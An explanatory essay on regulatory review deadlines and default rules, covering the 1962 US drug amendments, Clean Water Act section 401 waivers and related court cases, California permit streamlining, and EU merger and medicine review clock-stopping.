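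Hooper and Henderson also repeat a story that the review took so long because Kelsey had lost part of Merrell's file. It comes from a man who says he worked with her at Lederle Laboratories after her FDA career. Her memoir mentions Lederle only as the funder of a teaching fellowship she held from 1954 to 1957. The story deserves little weight, since two other reviewers also found faults in the application.

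The case is often described as a narrow escape from approval by default, and it was narrow in the sense that Merrell could have started selling if the first letter had gone out a day later. The FDA would then have needed evidence of harm to stop it. But the agency had already found a way around the rule, which it also used on ordinary applications. The default still put a burden on the reviewer, who had to find and write down specific objections every time the clock restarted. Meanwhile, Murray complained to the reviewer's superiors and tried to have the file moved to someone else. A reviewer could have avoided this work and pressure by doing nothing and letting the drug be approved.

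### Approval after 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had pushed for tighter drug laws since 1959, mainly out of concern about prices, but had made little progress. After the thalidomide story reached the newspapers in the summer of 1962, Congress unanimously passed a bill, which became law on October 10.

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it. The FDA had 180 days from filing, or longer if both sides agreed, to approve the application or offer the company a hearing on whether it could be approved. An applicant would usually have reason to agree to an extension, since the alternative was a hearing about refusing its drug. If the FDA missed the deadline, the statute provided no consequence, and the company still could not sell the drug.

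The amendments also meant that a company now had to provide "substantial evidence" that its drug worked, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. Hooper and Henderson find this perverse, because thalidomide worked well as a sedative and the 1938 act already allowed the FDA to refuse unsafe drugs. Their criticism of the efficacy rule is fair, but other parts of the law did address what had happened, by letting the FDA require animal results before any human testing and making doctors obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions.

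In 1984 Congress set the same 180-day deadline for generic drugs, again with no means of enforcement, as Mulligan (2021) notes in *Peltzman Revisited*. The FDA was missing this deadline when Barr Laboratories sued. By 2015 the median generic application took 42 months.

### Peltzman's estimate

The best-known estimate of the 1962 law's effect on new drugs came from the economist Sam Peltzman in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient not previously sold in the country. Based on how introductions had followed growth in demand before 1962, he projected that 41 a year would have appeared afterwards without the law. The actual figure was 16, about 60% fewer. According to Mulligan, American introductions also fell 54% relative to British ones.

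A fall of that size could be good news if the missing drugs were useless, since the law was meant to remove useless drugs. Peltzman tested this with sales data. If advertising had been misleading doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped as they learned how well it worked. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference.

Peltzman therefore put the savings on ineffective drugs at only about $100 million a year. He estimated that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year from fewer new drugs and less information about them, and about $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year, which he compared to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

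The FDA answered Peltzman at Senate hearings in early 1973. Its officials said the decline had begun before 1962, which Peltzman had tried to allow for in his projection. They also argued that he was counting the wrong thing, because the number of important new drugs had stayed about level for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that "important" was a subjective category, and that an unpublished version of the agency's list did show a significant fall. Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that he name one valuable drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman declined, saying he was not a pharmacologist and that much of the loss was in drugs nobody had developed.

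Nelson's other objection was stronger. Peltzman measured a drug's worth by what doctors prescribed, and Nelson mentioned a drug that doctors prescribed often even though most experts thought they should rarely use it. If doctors are slow to notice that a drug does not work, steady sales over four years are weak evidence that it does.

Peltzman's total is also of limited use in deciding who should bear the cost of a late review, because it can't separate the effects of proof of efficacy, controls on testing and affirmative approval, which the 1962 law introduced together. Most of the cost probably came from the testing. Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a drug it marketed in 1958, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 pages for an anesthetic in 1968. By 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to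 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Since the FDA could already hold drugs back with incompleteness letters, the change of default by itself can account for only a small part of the 60%.

### The drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, named the drugs that Peltzman would not. He compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found that the United States was well behind, which critics called the "drug lag". He also surveyed doctors in both countries. British doctors considered the extra drugs important, while American doctors had mostly never heard of them. He concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by its caution.

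Two of the drugs in dispute were practolol and oxprenolol, heart medicines that some asthma patients could take when the one American equivalent was unsafe for them. But in the mid-1970s practolol's maker withdrew the tablets from general use after British doctors linked them to severe eye damage.

The review itself did cause part of the lag. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff members told Seidman that a single official could block them, distrusted whatever the companies told him and thought there were enough drugs already. His position was much like Kelsey's in 1961, except that he didn't need to write a letter every 60 days to hold up a drug. FDA management began to remove such bottlenecks in 1970. By September 1974 the director of its drug bureau had retracted the agency's earlier denials of a lag, and Wardell told senators that the FDA had "improved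 markedly".

But the pressures on officials had not changed. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticize approvals, but that he could not find one in the agency's history about a failure to approve a drug.

The agency was responsible for only part of the delay. *Rx*, a 1979 article in the magazine *Regulation*, summarized an investigation by Congress's auditors, who traced the approval delays to several causes. Changes in the law could fix some of them, but most required the FDA and the companies to work better. Congress left the 180-day deadline without a penalty, and in 1992 it introduced user fees to pay for more reviewers.

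## Water certification and California permits: silence as consent

Congress ended approval by default for drugs in 1962, but in 1970 it wrote a similar rule into water pollution law, and that rule is still in force. A company that wants a federal license for a dam, a pipeline or any other project that may discharge into the nation's waters first needs the state where the discharge begins to certify that the project will meet water quality requirements. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act (33 U.S.C. 1341), the state must act within a reasonable period, and no later than a year after receiving the request. If it does not, the federal agency can issue the license without the certification.

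This is a deemed waiver, so the project still needs the federal agency's approval. But the state loses its power to block the license by refusing certification, or to attach conditions that become part of the license, such as a minimum flow of water for fish. Congress wanted to keep states from blocking projects by ignoring them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the act, quotes the 1970 conference report's concern that a state's "sheer inactivity" would frustrate federal applications in *Updating the Water Quality Certification Regulations* (2026).

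### Restarting the year

Most certificates take far less than a year. EPA's *Economic Analysis for the Final 2023 Clean Water Act Section 401* (2023) used figures from 14 states and found that most decided within 60 to 90 days. North Carolina handled about 2,250 applications in the two years to June 2017 and issued more than 90% of them in under 60 days. Only 32 took longer than six months, and the state spent over four months of that time waiting for the applicant to send information. Once it had all the information, it decided in 21 days on average.

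For big projects, however, a state may want fish studies, a plan for monitoring water quality or a separate review under its own environmental law, and these can easily take more than a year. Hydropower licenses run for 30 to 50 years, so when one comes up for renewal the last full set of data may be decades old. The state then has to choose between certifying a project it doesn't understand and losing its authority over the project.

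A state that needs more time can deny the request "without prejudice", which leaves the applicant free to file again. Alternatively, the applicant can withdraw and resubmit the request, on the theory that refiling starts a new year. Several states relied on withdrawal and resubmission for decades. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydropower dams and interstate gas pipelines, had misgivings about the practice but at first accepted it.

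Applicants often had their own reasons to go along. Resubmitting spared them a denial and gave them more time to negotiate conditions. The D.C. Circuit's *Village of Morrisville, Vermont v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes a further reason for owners of existing dams. When a hydropower license expires, the owner can keep running the dam on annual licenses that carry over the old terms. If newer environmental standards are stricter, delay lets the owner keep operating under the weaker ones. Delay may therefore save a dam owner money, though it costs a company waiting to build a pipeline.

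FERC complained that states were routinely using section 401 to hold federal licensing hostage. Of the 43 license applications before it, 27 were waiting for a state certificate when it filed its briefs in the case that ended the most blatant version of the practice. Four of those 27 had been pending for more than ten years.

### Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC

The case concerned a chain of dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. Their license dated from 1954 and expired in 2006, after which the owner, PacifiCorp, ran them on annual licenses. The dams did not meet modern environmental standards, and upgrading all of them was presumably not worth the cost. In 2004 PacifiCorp had asked FERC to relicense the upper dams and let it decommission the lower ones. It requested certificates from both states in 2006, and by the time the case was argued, FERC needed nothing else.

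In 2008 PacifiCorp began settlement talks with the two states, several tribes, farmers, ranchers, fishermen and conservation groups. They signed an agreement in 2010 that aimed to decommission the dams by 2020 and made PacifiCorp pay for environmental measures in the meantime. The agreement also put the states' reviews on hold and required PacifiCorp to withdraw and refile its requests as often as necessary to keep the states from losing their authority. Each year the company did this with a one-page letter that withdrew and resubmitted the same request.

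The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation is downstream of the dams, had not signed the agreement. In May 2012 it asked FERC to declare that the states had waived their authority. FERC called the delay regrettable but refused, reasoning that each letter was a new request with its own one-year deadline. The tribe went to court in December 2014. Federal money for the original plan had never arrived, so the judges put the case on hold while the parties tried a revised one, then took it up again in 2018.

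The D.C. Circuit ruled for the tribe in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* on January 25, 2019. Judge David Sentelle wrote that PacifiCorp's resubmissions "were not new requests at all". The states had agreed in writing not to act, and he called this "deliberate and contractual idleness", the failure to act that triggers a waiver. If the court allowed it, states and applicants could postpone a federal license indefinitely.

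FERC had warned that a waiver would achieve nothing, because it would then have to deny PacifiCorp's license, and the company would have to file a plan to decommission the dams that needed new certificates from the same two states. The court replied that a practical problem could not override the statute, and that a waiver would at least bring the tribe and FERC back to the bargaining table. It also suggested that the dams might already have been coming down if FERC had enforced the deadline when it first passed. The four lower dams came down in 2023 and 2024.

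In this case the applicant and the agency were allies, though a missed deadline is usually thought to set an impatient applicant against a slow agency. The party that wanted the deadline enforced was a downstream neighbor with no part in the application, so nobody would have invoked the waiver if only applicants had been able to.

The ruling was narrower than its language suggests. The court declined to decide how different a resubmitted request must be to count as new, or whether an applicant could withdraw a request and file a wholly new one. It also stressed that PacifiCorp's file had been complete for more than a decade, so the states could not claim they lacked information.

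### Who asked for the withdrawal

FERC applied the ruling broadly at first. *FERC's Clean Water Action Section 401 Waiver Analysis Continues to Evolve* (2021), from the law firm newsletter Troutman Energy Report, notes that the commission repeatedly found a waiver where a state had asked or directed an applicant to resubmit. In one such order, FERC (2019) held that California had lost its authority over a Placer County Water Agency hydropower project because the state had explicitly requested resubmissions over five years. New York instead asked a pipeline company to agree in writing to a later date of receipt, so that the one-year review period would start later. FERC treated that as a waiver too, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2021.

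But courts soon began to protect states whose applicants had resubmitted on their own initiative, as the Fourth Circuit did in a North Carolina case in 2021 and the Ninth Circuit in a California case in 2022. In both cases, the state had gone along with the resubmissions, but the judges did not find that it had arranged them. The consequence of a missed deadline therefore came to depend on whose idea the delay was, which is often hard to establish years later.

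Morrisville, a village in northern Vermont, has run a small group of dams under a federal license since 1981. It asked the state for a certificate in January 2014. Vermont wanted more data and much stricter conditions than the village had planned, and the two sides negotiated for months. In November 2014 Morrisville withdrew its request and refiled it, saying in a letter that this was to accommodate the state's review of its proposals. In September 2015 it did so again because its trustees wanted new cost estimates. Vermont agreed to the second extension on condition that the village accept its recommendations on water flow, and said it would allow no delay past December.

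Less than a year later, Vermont issued the certificate with conditions, including a minimum water level for one reservoir. Morrisville challenged the conditions in state court and lost. Morrisville then argued that Vermont had waived its authority when it let the village resubmit its application. A waiver would have voided the conditions.

The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in May 2025, in an opinion by Judge Harry Edwards, who had set out the TRAC factors for judging agency delay in 1984. Morrisville pointed to internal correspondence about a suggestion from state officials that it withdraw and resubmit. The court gave more weight to evidence that the village had weighed the costs and benefits and wanted time to bargain for better terms. The result seems right. Otherwise an applicant could ask for more time, wait for the answer, and then cite the delay to cancel an answer it disliked.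 Still, a letter written to "accommodate" the state is odd evidence that the village made the decision alone, and another panel might have read the same evidence differently.

In the same case, FERC did not act in time on Morrisville's request to reconsider its order. Under the Federal Power Act, that silence counted as a denial, so Morrisville could go straight to court, which an applicant waiting for affirmative approval usually cannot do.

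### Denials to save the deadline

After 2019, a state that needed more time could deny the request instead. When two irrigation districts sought certificates for their dams before California had finished its own environmental review, the state denied the requests without prejudice. The districts argued that this was just another way of stalling. In *Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that a denial is an action, so the state had met its deadline. The law firm Nossaman LLP's *EPA Proposes Limitations To States' Clean Water Act Section 401 Permitting Power* (2026) lists California among the states that use such denials to gain time.

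A resubmission and a protective denial have nearly the same practical effect on the applicant, which has to file again and wait up to another year either way. But a denial is a formal decision, so the applicant can challenge it in court.

Nobody has counted these denials nationally. EPA's 2023 analysis found that only five states' websites had usable public data on certification decisions. New York reported denying about eight of roughly 4,000 requests a year. Oregon denied either five or eleven between 1999 and 2020, depending on which of two official letters is right. These figures show that denials of any kind were rare, but neither state separated denials on the merits from denials meant to protect its authority. New York's letter dates from 2019, so it can't show whether states began refusing more often after the Hoopa Valley ruling.

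Waivers are just as poorly recorded. Wisconsin told EPA that over 30 years it had certified 41 dams regulated by FERC, denied none and waived its review of 43. EPA notes that states also waive review because they lack the staff to do it, so a waiver does not mean that a state thought a dam was harmless.

### Three federal rewrites

EPA's original 1971 rule left the deadline largely to the federal licensing agency, with six months as the norm. Since 2020 EPA has rewritten the rule three times, alternately favoring applicants and states.

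| Rule | What a request must contain | May a state ask the applicant to withdraw? | What the state reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | No general federal list | Not addressed | The whole activity |
| 2020 | One federal list | No | Discharges only |
| 2023 | A federal minimum, plus items the state adds | Not prohibited | The activity |
| 2026 | One federal list | No | Discharges only |

Under the 2020 rule, the federal agency could also treat a state's denial of a certificate as a failure to act if the state hadn't followed the rule's procedures, so a state could lose its authority because of a paperwork mistake. A federal judge in California threw out the rule without deciding whether it was unlawful, and the Ninth Circuit held in February 2023 that the judge had no power to do that, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. EPA published a replacement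 rule that September.

The 2023 rule gave states more flexibility. If the state and the federal agency could not agree on a deadline, the default was six months. The deadline was automatically extended, to no more than one year in total, if the state's public notice procedures took longer or if an event such as a natural disaster or government shutdown caused a delay.

On December 2, 2026, EPA (2026) announced the latest version of its rule on state Clean Water Act 401 reviews, which will take effect 60 days after publication, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026). The rule bars states and tribes from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests. It requires the same information in every request and lets a state change a certificate only if the applicant agrees. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin said that some states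 had "weaponized" the process to block projects for reasons unrelated to water quality. The January proposal had also dropped automatic extensions, leaving states to negotiate extra time with the federal agency within the one-year limit.

The single checklist would settle an old argument about when the clock starts. New York once claimed that its year began only when it judged an application complete. The Second Circuit rejected this in 2018 because a state could then keep asking for more information forever. Under the January proposal, the clock starts once the state receives a request with every item on the federal list. The applicant already has most of these items, such as a copy of its federal application, a map of the discharges and any water quality studies it used. EPA acknowledged that they may be enough to start the clock but not to make a decision.

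Because of that gap, states will probably issue more protective denials. A state that lacks information can ask for more before its deadline, but if the data do not arrive, EPA's proposal points to denial as the remedy. The proposal left states free to deny without prejudice and applicants free to withdraw on their own initiative. EPA said it wanted a bright line because a test of the state's motives would be hard to apply. But a state can still signal that it will deny the request on day 364, and an applicant that withdraws in response has done so on its own initiative. Courts will have to keep reading old emails to work out whether the state suggested the withdrawal.

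California had asked EPA to abandon the proposal. In a February letter, the California State Water Resources Control Board (2026) said it would fall back on state law to protect the state's rivers. It added that this might not always be possible and would cost both the state and applicants more. States and environmental groups are likely to sue over the final rule, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Trump Administration limits states' authority to block pipeline construction* (2026). The article also cites a New York Times figure that states and tribes sign off on 95% of the permits the Army Corps of Engineers approves, which suggests that the dispute concerns a small number of large projects.

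### California's Permit Streamlining Act

California's Permit Streamlining Act of 1977 (Government Code section 65920 and following) sets deadlines for cities, counties and state agencies to decide on development permits. If an agency misses the final deadline, the project can count as approved.

The process starts with a completeness check. The agency has 30 days to tell the applicant in writing whether the application is complete. If it doesn't, the law treats the application as complete. If something is missing, the agency has to list it and may not add to the list later. Each time the applicant resubmits, the agency gets another 30 days.

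The deadline for a decision depends on the environmental review that California requires before most projects. The agency has 60 days after finding the project exempt from that review or adopting a short statement that the project will do no significant harm. If the project needed a full environmental impact report, the agency normally has 180 days after certifying the report, and less for housing. The agency and the applicant can agree to one extension of up to 90 days.

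If the deadline passes, the law deems the permit approved only if the public has received the notice it would have had before an ordinary decision. This condition reflects a 1979 ruling by the California Supreme Court, *Horn v. County of Ventura*, which held that neighbors have a constitutional right to notice and a hearing before a county approves a development that would substantially affect their property. Without the condition, a city could deprive neighbors of that right by missing the deadline.

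The agency usually sends such notices, so it could block deemed approval by failing to send one. The act therefore lets the applicant give the notice itself. The applicant must wait 60 days after the missed deadline and warn the agency a week in advance. The notice must state that the project will be approved if the agency does not act within another 60 days.

The city should decide on an exempt project by day 60. If it doesn't, the applicant can publish its notice on day 120 at the earliest and get the permit on day 180, three times the original limit. The city, now formally warned, can still refuse the project during those last 60 days. If it had merely forgotten the application, the warning will probably prompt a decision, which may be the most useful thing the procedure does.

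Applicants cannot claim deemed approval without the required public notice. In *Mahon v. County of San Mateo* (2006), a state appeals court held that an ordinary hearing notice was not enough, because it did not tell neighbors that the project could be approved through inaction. The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning in *American Tower Corporation v. City of San Diego* (2014), rejecting a company's claim that the city had approved its cell tower permits by missing the deadline. Such cases are a poor guide to how often deemed approval succeeds, because an applicant has no reason to sue when a permit is approved through inaction and no neighbors object.

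A city that wants to avoid the deadline has easier methods than withholding notice. It can find an application incomplete, which restarts the 30-day review with each resubmission, though the act limits the new demands it can add. It can also go slowly on the environmental review, because the deadline for a decision does not start running until that review is done. State law sets a one-year limit for environmental impact reports, but a project is not automatically approved if the city misses it. The act covers only permits, so it does not apply to any rezoning a project needs, which is a legislative decision.

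The legislature has acted against some of these methods for housing. A 2023 law, AB 1633, lets developers treat certain refusals to complete environmental review as an unlawful disapproval of their project. In June 2025 AB 130 exempted much urban infill housing from the state's environmental review and gave agencies 30 days to decide on projects that use the exemption, counted from the end of consultation with Native American tribes. It also extended the Permit Streamlining Act to housing approvals that involve no discretion. The exemption may matter more than the shorter deadline, because it removes most of the environmental step, where stalling was easiest.

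### Federal environmental reviews: a deadline and a judge

Congress chose a different consequence for late reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before deciding on them. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 gives agencies two years for a full environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment (42 U.S.C. 4336a). An agency that can't finish in time may extend the deadline by as much time as it needs after consulting the applicant.

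If the agency misses the deadline, the project's sponsor can go to court. If the judge agrees that the agency is late, the judge must set a schedule for it to finish within 90 days, unless the law requires something that takes longer. The project is not approved automatically when the deadline passes. Automatic approval would be awkward because the review is a study, and the permit is a separate decision that a different agency may make.

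This remedy is stronger than the ordinary lawsuit over agency delay because the judge does not have to weigh whether the delay is unreasonable, and can't decline to set a date because other applicants are also waiting. The sponsor still has to pay to sue an agency whose goodwill it needs, and the agency has an easy defense because it can extend its own deadline. Only the sponsor can use the remedy, so a group like the Hoopa Valley Tribe could not. In 2025 Congress let sponsors halve the deadline by paying 125% of the review's expected cost.

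### Silence in European law

Under the European Union's Services Directive of 2006, many business licenses count as granted if the authority doesn't respond in time. Article 13 requires national authorities to set the time limit in advance and lets them extend it only once. Member states may choose another rule if it is justified by an overriding public interest, including the legitimate interest of a third party.

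Spain's general law on administrative procedure, Law 39/2015, treats an authority's silence as consent to most applications but as refusal where the activity could harm the environment. Section 401 does nearly the reverse, since a state's silence removes an environmental check. Spanish law also makes a silent approval void if the applicant lacked the essential requirements for the right it claims. This protects the public from the worst accidental approvals, but a business relying on silence can't be sure its permit is valid.

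It is hard to measure whether such rules speed up decisions. An approval by silence may leave no document to count, and a hasty refusal issued on the last day counts as on time. A fair test would have to compare the same kinds of application before and after a change in the default, and track refusals, repeat filings and later harm as well as processing time.

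## European merger and medicine reviews: stopping the clock

Under EU merger law, companies may merge if the European Commission, the EU's executive body, misses its review deadline, much as a Spanish applicant may go ahead when the authority doesn't reply. The Commission can accept this rule because the clock stops while the companies owe it information. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also stops its clock, but no drug reaches the market just because the agency is late. In the debate over the EU's AI Act, "stop the clock" instead means postponing the dates on which the law's duties begin.

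### The limits, in working days

The European Union (2004) merger regulation covers deals between companies with large sales, for example more than €5 billion worldwide combined and more than €250 million in the EU for each of at least two of them. The companies must notify the Commission and then wait.

Phase one lasts 25 working days and starts the day after the Commission has a complete notification. It lasts 35 if the companies offer commitments, such as selling a factory, or if a member state asks to take over the case. By the end the Commission must clear the merger or, if it has "serious doubts", open an in-depth investigation. About 3% of notified mergers reach that stage, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide.

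That second phase lasts 90 working days, or 105 if the companies offer commitments on or after the 55th day. The companies may ask for more time once, within the first 15 working days, and the Commission may extend the limit later with the companies' consent. These extensions together cannot exceed 20 working days, so phase two can last at most 125, or about six months.

Under Article 10(6), a merger counts as approved if the Commission has not decided on it in time. Similarly, if the companies ask the Commission before filing to pass a case to a member state, the regulation treats that state as having agreed if it does not respond within 15 working days.

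Under the regulation, the Commission may also let companies carry out a deal before its review ends, after weighing the harm that waiting does to them or to others against the threat to competition. In a public takeover bid, the buyer may acquire the shares at once as long as it does not vote them.

### How a pause starts and ends

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/914* (2023), the European Commission normally begins with a simple request for information that sets a deadline. If the company misses the deadline or sends only part of the answer, the Commission can adopt a formal decision demanding the rest. The clock then counts as stopped from the day after the original deadline, even if the decision came later. It restarts when the complete and correct answer arrives, or when the Commission tells the companies that it no longer needs the information.

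Refusing an inspection or failing to report an important change in the facts also stops the clock. If a customer or competitor is slow to answer, the clock keeps running unless one of the merging companies is responsible. The companies therefore bear the risk of delays they cause, and the Commission bears the risk of delays by third parties. After a pause, the count resumes where it stopped, whereas Frances Kelsey's incompleteness letters restarted the count from the beginning.

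The regulation says that the limits shall "exceptionally" be suspended. *Analysing EC Merger Decisions* (2021) found that the Commission paused 17% of its phase two investigations from 2005 to 2009, 50% in the next five years and 60% from 2015 to 2019. Cases with a pause had about 1.5 on average. In 2025 the Commission paused every phase two review that it opened or concluded, according to A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane?*

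The rise may mean that the Commission asks for more information, that companies give worse answers, or that both sides have learned to use the pause. Ormosi (2009) argues in *Are all mergers equally delay-averse?* that some companies withhold information on purpose, while others are careless. A company that fears a long investigation can use the extra weeks to prepare an offer that would avoid it. Ormosi thinks deliberate withholding may be socially useful, since it can produce a settlement, and that carelessness may be a sign of an inefficient merger. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a particular pause is due to strategy or carelessness.

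### Hyundai and Daewoo

In March 2019 the South Korean shipbuilder Hyundai Heavy Industries agreed to take over its rival Daewoo in a deal worth about $1.8 billion. Both companies were among the three largest builders of big ships that carry liquefied natural gas. The European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* (2022), written by the official who checks that companies get a fair procedure, gives the dates of each pause in the Commission's review.

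| Period | Calendar days | Review clock |
|---|---|---|
| From signing (March 8, 2019) to filing (November 12, 2019) | 249 | Not started |
| Phase one, to December 17, 2019 | 35 | Running |
| Phase two, to January 22, 2020 | 36 | Running |
| January 23 to February 21, 2020 | 30 | Stopped |
| February 22 to March 30, 2020 | 38 | Running |
| March 31 to June 2, 2020 | 64 | Stopped |
| June 3 to July 12, 2020 | 40 | Running |
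| July 13, 2020 to November 18, 2021 | 494 | Stopped |
| November 19, 2021 to January 13, 2022 | 56 | Running |

The Commission opened phase two on the 25th working day, the last day allowed. Hyundai asked for the full 20-day extension, which raised the phase two limit to 110 working days. The Commission blocked the merger on January 13, 2022, on about the 105th working day of phase two. Officially, the whole review took about 130 working days. The decision came 1,042 calendar days after signing and 793 after filing, and the clock was running for 205 of the days since filing.

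Each pause came after Hyundai failed to answer a Commission request on time. It had two weeks to answer the first request, less than a week to answer the second, sent on March 24, 2020, and five working days to answer the third, which the Commission dated Sunday, July 5. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, attributed the first two pauses to the coronavirus outbreak. That is plausible for the second pause but much less plausible for the first, which began in January.

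The third pause lasted 16 months, and the published record doesn't explain why one questionnaire took so long. The European Commission kept investigating during those months, which did not count against its time limit. According to its prohibition decision, it collected information from the two companies and from others, and sent Hyundai a letter with new evidence in April 2021. It sent another on November 19, 2021, the day after the clock restarted.

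But Hyundai could have ended the pause at any time by answering. It had received the Commission's formal objections in June 2020 and had used up about two-thirds of the available days, so it had reasons not to hurry. The public version of the decision redacts several paragraphs of the procedural history, just before stating that Hyundai offered no formal commitments. The two sides may have spent part of the pause discussing what commitments might be enough. If so, this resembles the Klamath dams, where the delay suited both the applicant and the reviewers but burdened others.

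That somebody was probably Daewoo and its main shareholder, the state-owned Korea Development Bank, which waited almost three years to learn that it could not sell. Shipping companies may have gained from the wait, because the two yards remained separate while the clock was stopped. The European Commission's announcement of the decision, *Mergers* (2022), found that the merged company would have had at least 60% of the market and that prices would have gone up.

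### Omya's 119 questions

Omya, a Swiss company that sells minerals used to coat and fill paper, tried in court to overturn a pause in the review of its plan to buy several European plants from a competitor, J.M. Huber. In December 2005 the Commission stopped the clock because Omya had not answered a request for sales data. Omya sent the data, and on January 12, 2006 the Commission confirmed in writing that they were complete and that the deadline was now March 31. The next day the Commission told Omya that it intended to approve the deal.

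Then several member states and some of Omya's competitors objected. Officials rechecked the data and found errors. On March 3 they phoned Omya to suggest a voluntary extension of 20 working days, and said the Commission could stop the clock if Omya refused. Omya refused. On March 8 the Commission declared the January data partly incorrect, asked 4 general and 119 specific questions, and suspended the clock retroactively from December 8, which cancelled about nine weeks that had already counted.

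Omya said the Commission was buying time to pursue the new objections. The Court of First Instance disagreed in *Omya v Commission* (2009). It held that the Commission may demand corrections if it could reasonably have thought at the time that the errors might significantly affect its assessment. On such economic questions, the court would intervene only for an obvious error or a misuse of power. Misuse requires objective evidence that the Commission used its power for the wrong purpose, and a mixed motive is not enough if the main one is proper. An official had looked for as many errors as possible, which the court considered normal when checking data.

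The ruling is defensible, since Omya had not shown that its data were right. But it means that a letter confirming a file is complete gives companies little assurance, because the Commission can still reopen the file two months later. The court had also refused to fast-track the case, and it ruled in February 2009, more than two and a half years after the Commission had cleared the deal with conditions.

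### The wait before the filing

The clock cannot start until the companies file, and they seldom file without talking to the Commission first. In these pre-notification talks, the companies send drafts of the form and officials reply with questions until they are ready to accept it as complete. The merger regulation sets no limit on how long this lasts. Hyundai submitted its first draft in May 2019 and filed six months later.

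The Commission's rules describe the talks as an informal, confidential service that companies can request. The talks also protect the Commission from running out of time. Chambers explains that the phase one limit is the same however complex the case is, so officials do much of the work beforehand. An incomplete filing can hurt the companies too. In 2006 the French phone company SFR notified the Commission of its purchase of Tele2's French business, and the Commission declared the filing incomplete. According to Ormosi, the clock did not start until late February 2007, three months after the first filing, and rivals made offers for Tele2 in the meantime.

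Companies complain that the talks have become a review with no deadline. In *Real review timetables under the EU Merger Regulation*, Cook (2017), a lawyer who represents merging companies, measured the time between a deal's announcement and its formal filing. For ordinary phase one cases, the average rose from 53 days in 2000 to 112 in 2016. For simple cases, which use a shorter form, it rose from 46 days in 2005 to 65. The share of phase one cases that waited more than 100 days rose from 11% to 32%.

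These figures include time the companies spent drafting, and they exclude talks held in secret before the announcement. Cook argues that neither problem should distort the trend. He describes repeated rounds of questions even for harmless deals, with demands for internal documents and for market shares calculated in many different ways. He thought filing without the talks was "virtually impossible" in practice.

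More recent figures are higher, though they cover only the hardest cases. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026), from another law firm, found that mergers cleared in phase one with commitments spent an average of 10 months in pre-notification talks in 2025. The formal review that followed had a legal limit of 35 working days. The two mergers that went through phase two spent 8.4 months in talks and 7.1 months under formal review. Nearly 90% of the year's cases went through a simplified procedure, for which the talks may take only a week or two, according to Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*. Since 2023 the Commission has invited companies with the simplest cases to skip the talks.

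A strict deadline with approval by default probably contributes to this. The more serious the consequences of being late, the more the Commission will want to know before the clock starts. Doing the work earlier isn't necessarily wasteful, since somebody has to ask the questions at some point. But pre-notification has no deadline, and the official statistics on time limits leave it out. Britain's merger authority has at least begun to measure the period. According to A&O Shearman, the authority set itself a target of 40 working days, compared with a previous average of 65.

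Merger agreements usually have an end date, after which either side can walk away. Long reviews bring companies close to that date. In 2025 Anglo American and MMG moved their end date back by seven months because of the EU review. In the United States that year, buyers abandoned two deals because the agency had not finished by the date in the contract, so the delay had the same effect as a refusal.

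### Medicines: 210 days, with stops

The EMA assesses new medicines for the whole EU, and the Commission then grants or refuses authorization. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), the agency's scientific committee has 210 days from a valid application to give its opinion. When the committee asks the company for more information, the clock stops until the company answers.

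These pauses are a normal part of the timetable and do not imply that the company did anything wrong. The committee usually sends its main list of questions at day 120 and any remaining ones at day 180. The company normally gets three months to answer the first list and one month for the second, and can request more time if it gives reasons. Because the questions come at set points, a reviewer who falls behind has less opportunity to gain time by sending another question. The FDA instead extends its goal date when a company sends major new data late.

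The EMA's system requires affirmative approval, so stopping the clock serves a different purpose than in merger reviews. It separates the agency's time from the company's, which shows who was slow, but no approval depends on it.

When the Commission proposed a reform of EU medicines law in April 2023, it put the average time from application to authorization at about 400 days. The standard timetable adds up to nearly the same, with 210 days of assessment, about 120 for the company's answers and 67 for the Commission's decision. The company therefore accounts for roughly 30% of the wait. The share is higher for companies that ask for extra time, which some do because they applied before their data were ready.

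The proposal would cut the assessment to 180 days and the Commission's step to 46, saving 51 days if everyone keeps to the timetable. It would also let the agency end an assessment early if the data were too immature to finish it. This second change may matter as much for the total time, because shorter limits for officials don't shorten the company's 120 days. Both changes were part of a wider package on which negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2025.

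### When a pause is fair

In both systems, only the reviewer can stop the clock. That is reasonable only if something outside the reviewer's control triggers the pause. In merger cases a missed due date can trigger it, but the Commission sets the date. If it sends a long questionnaire and allows five working days, it has a good chance of getting a pause. The hearing officer in the Hyundai case concluded that the Commission had respected the company's rights, but did so in January 2022, two days before the final decision. It would be fairer to let someone outside the case team settle a disputed due date within a few days, while the answer still matters.

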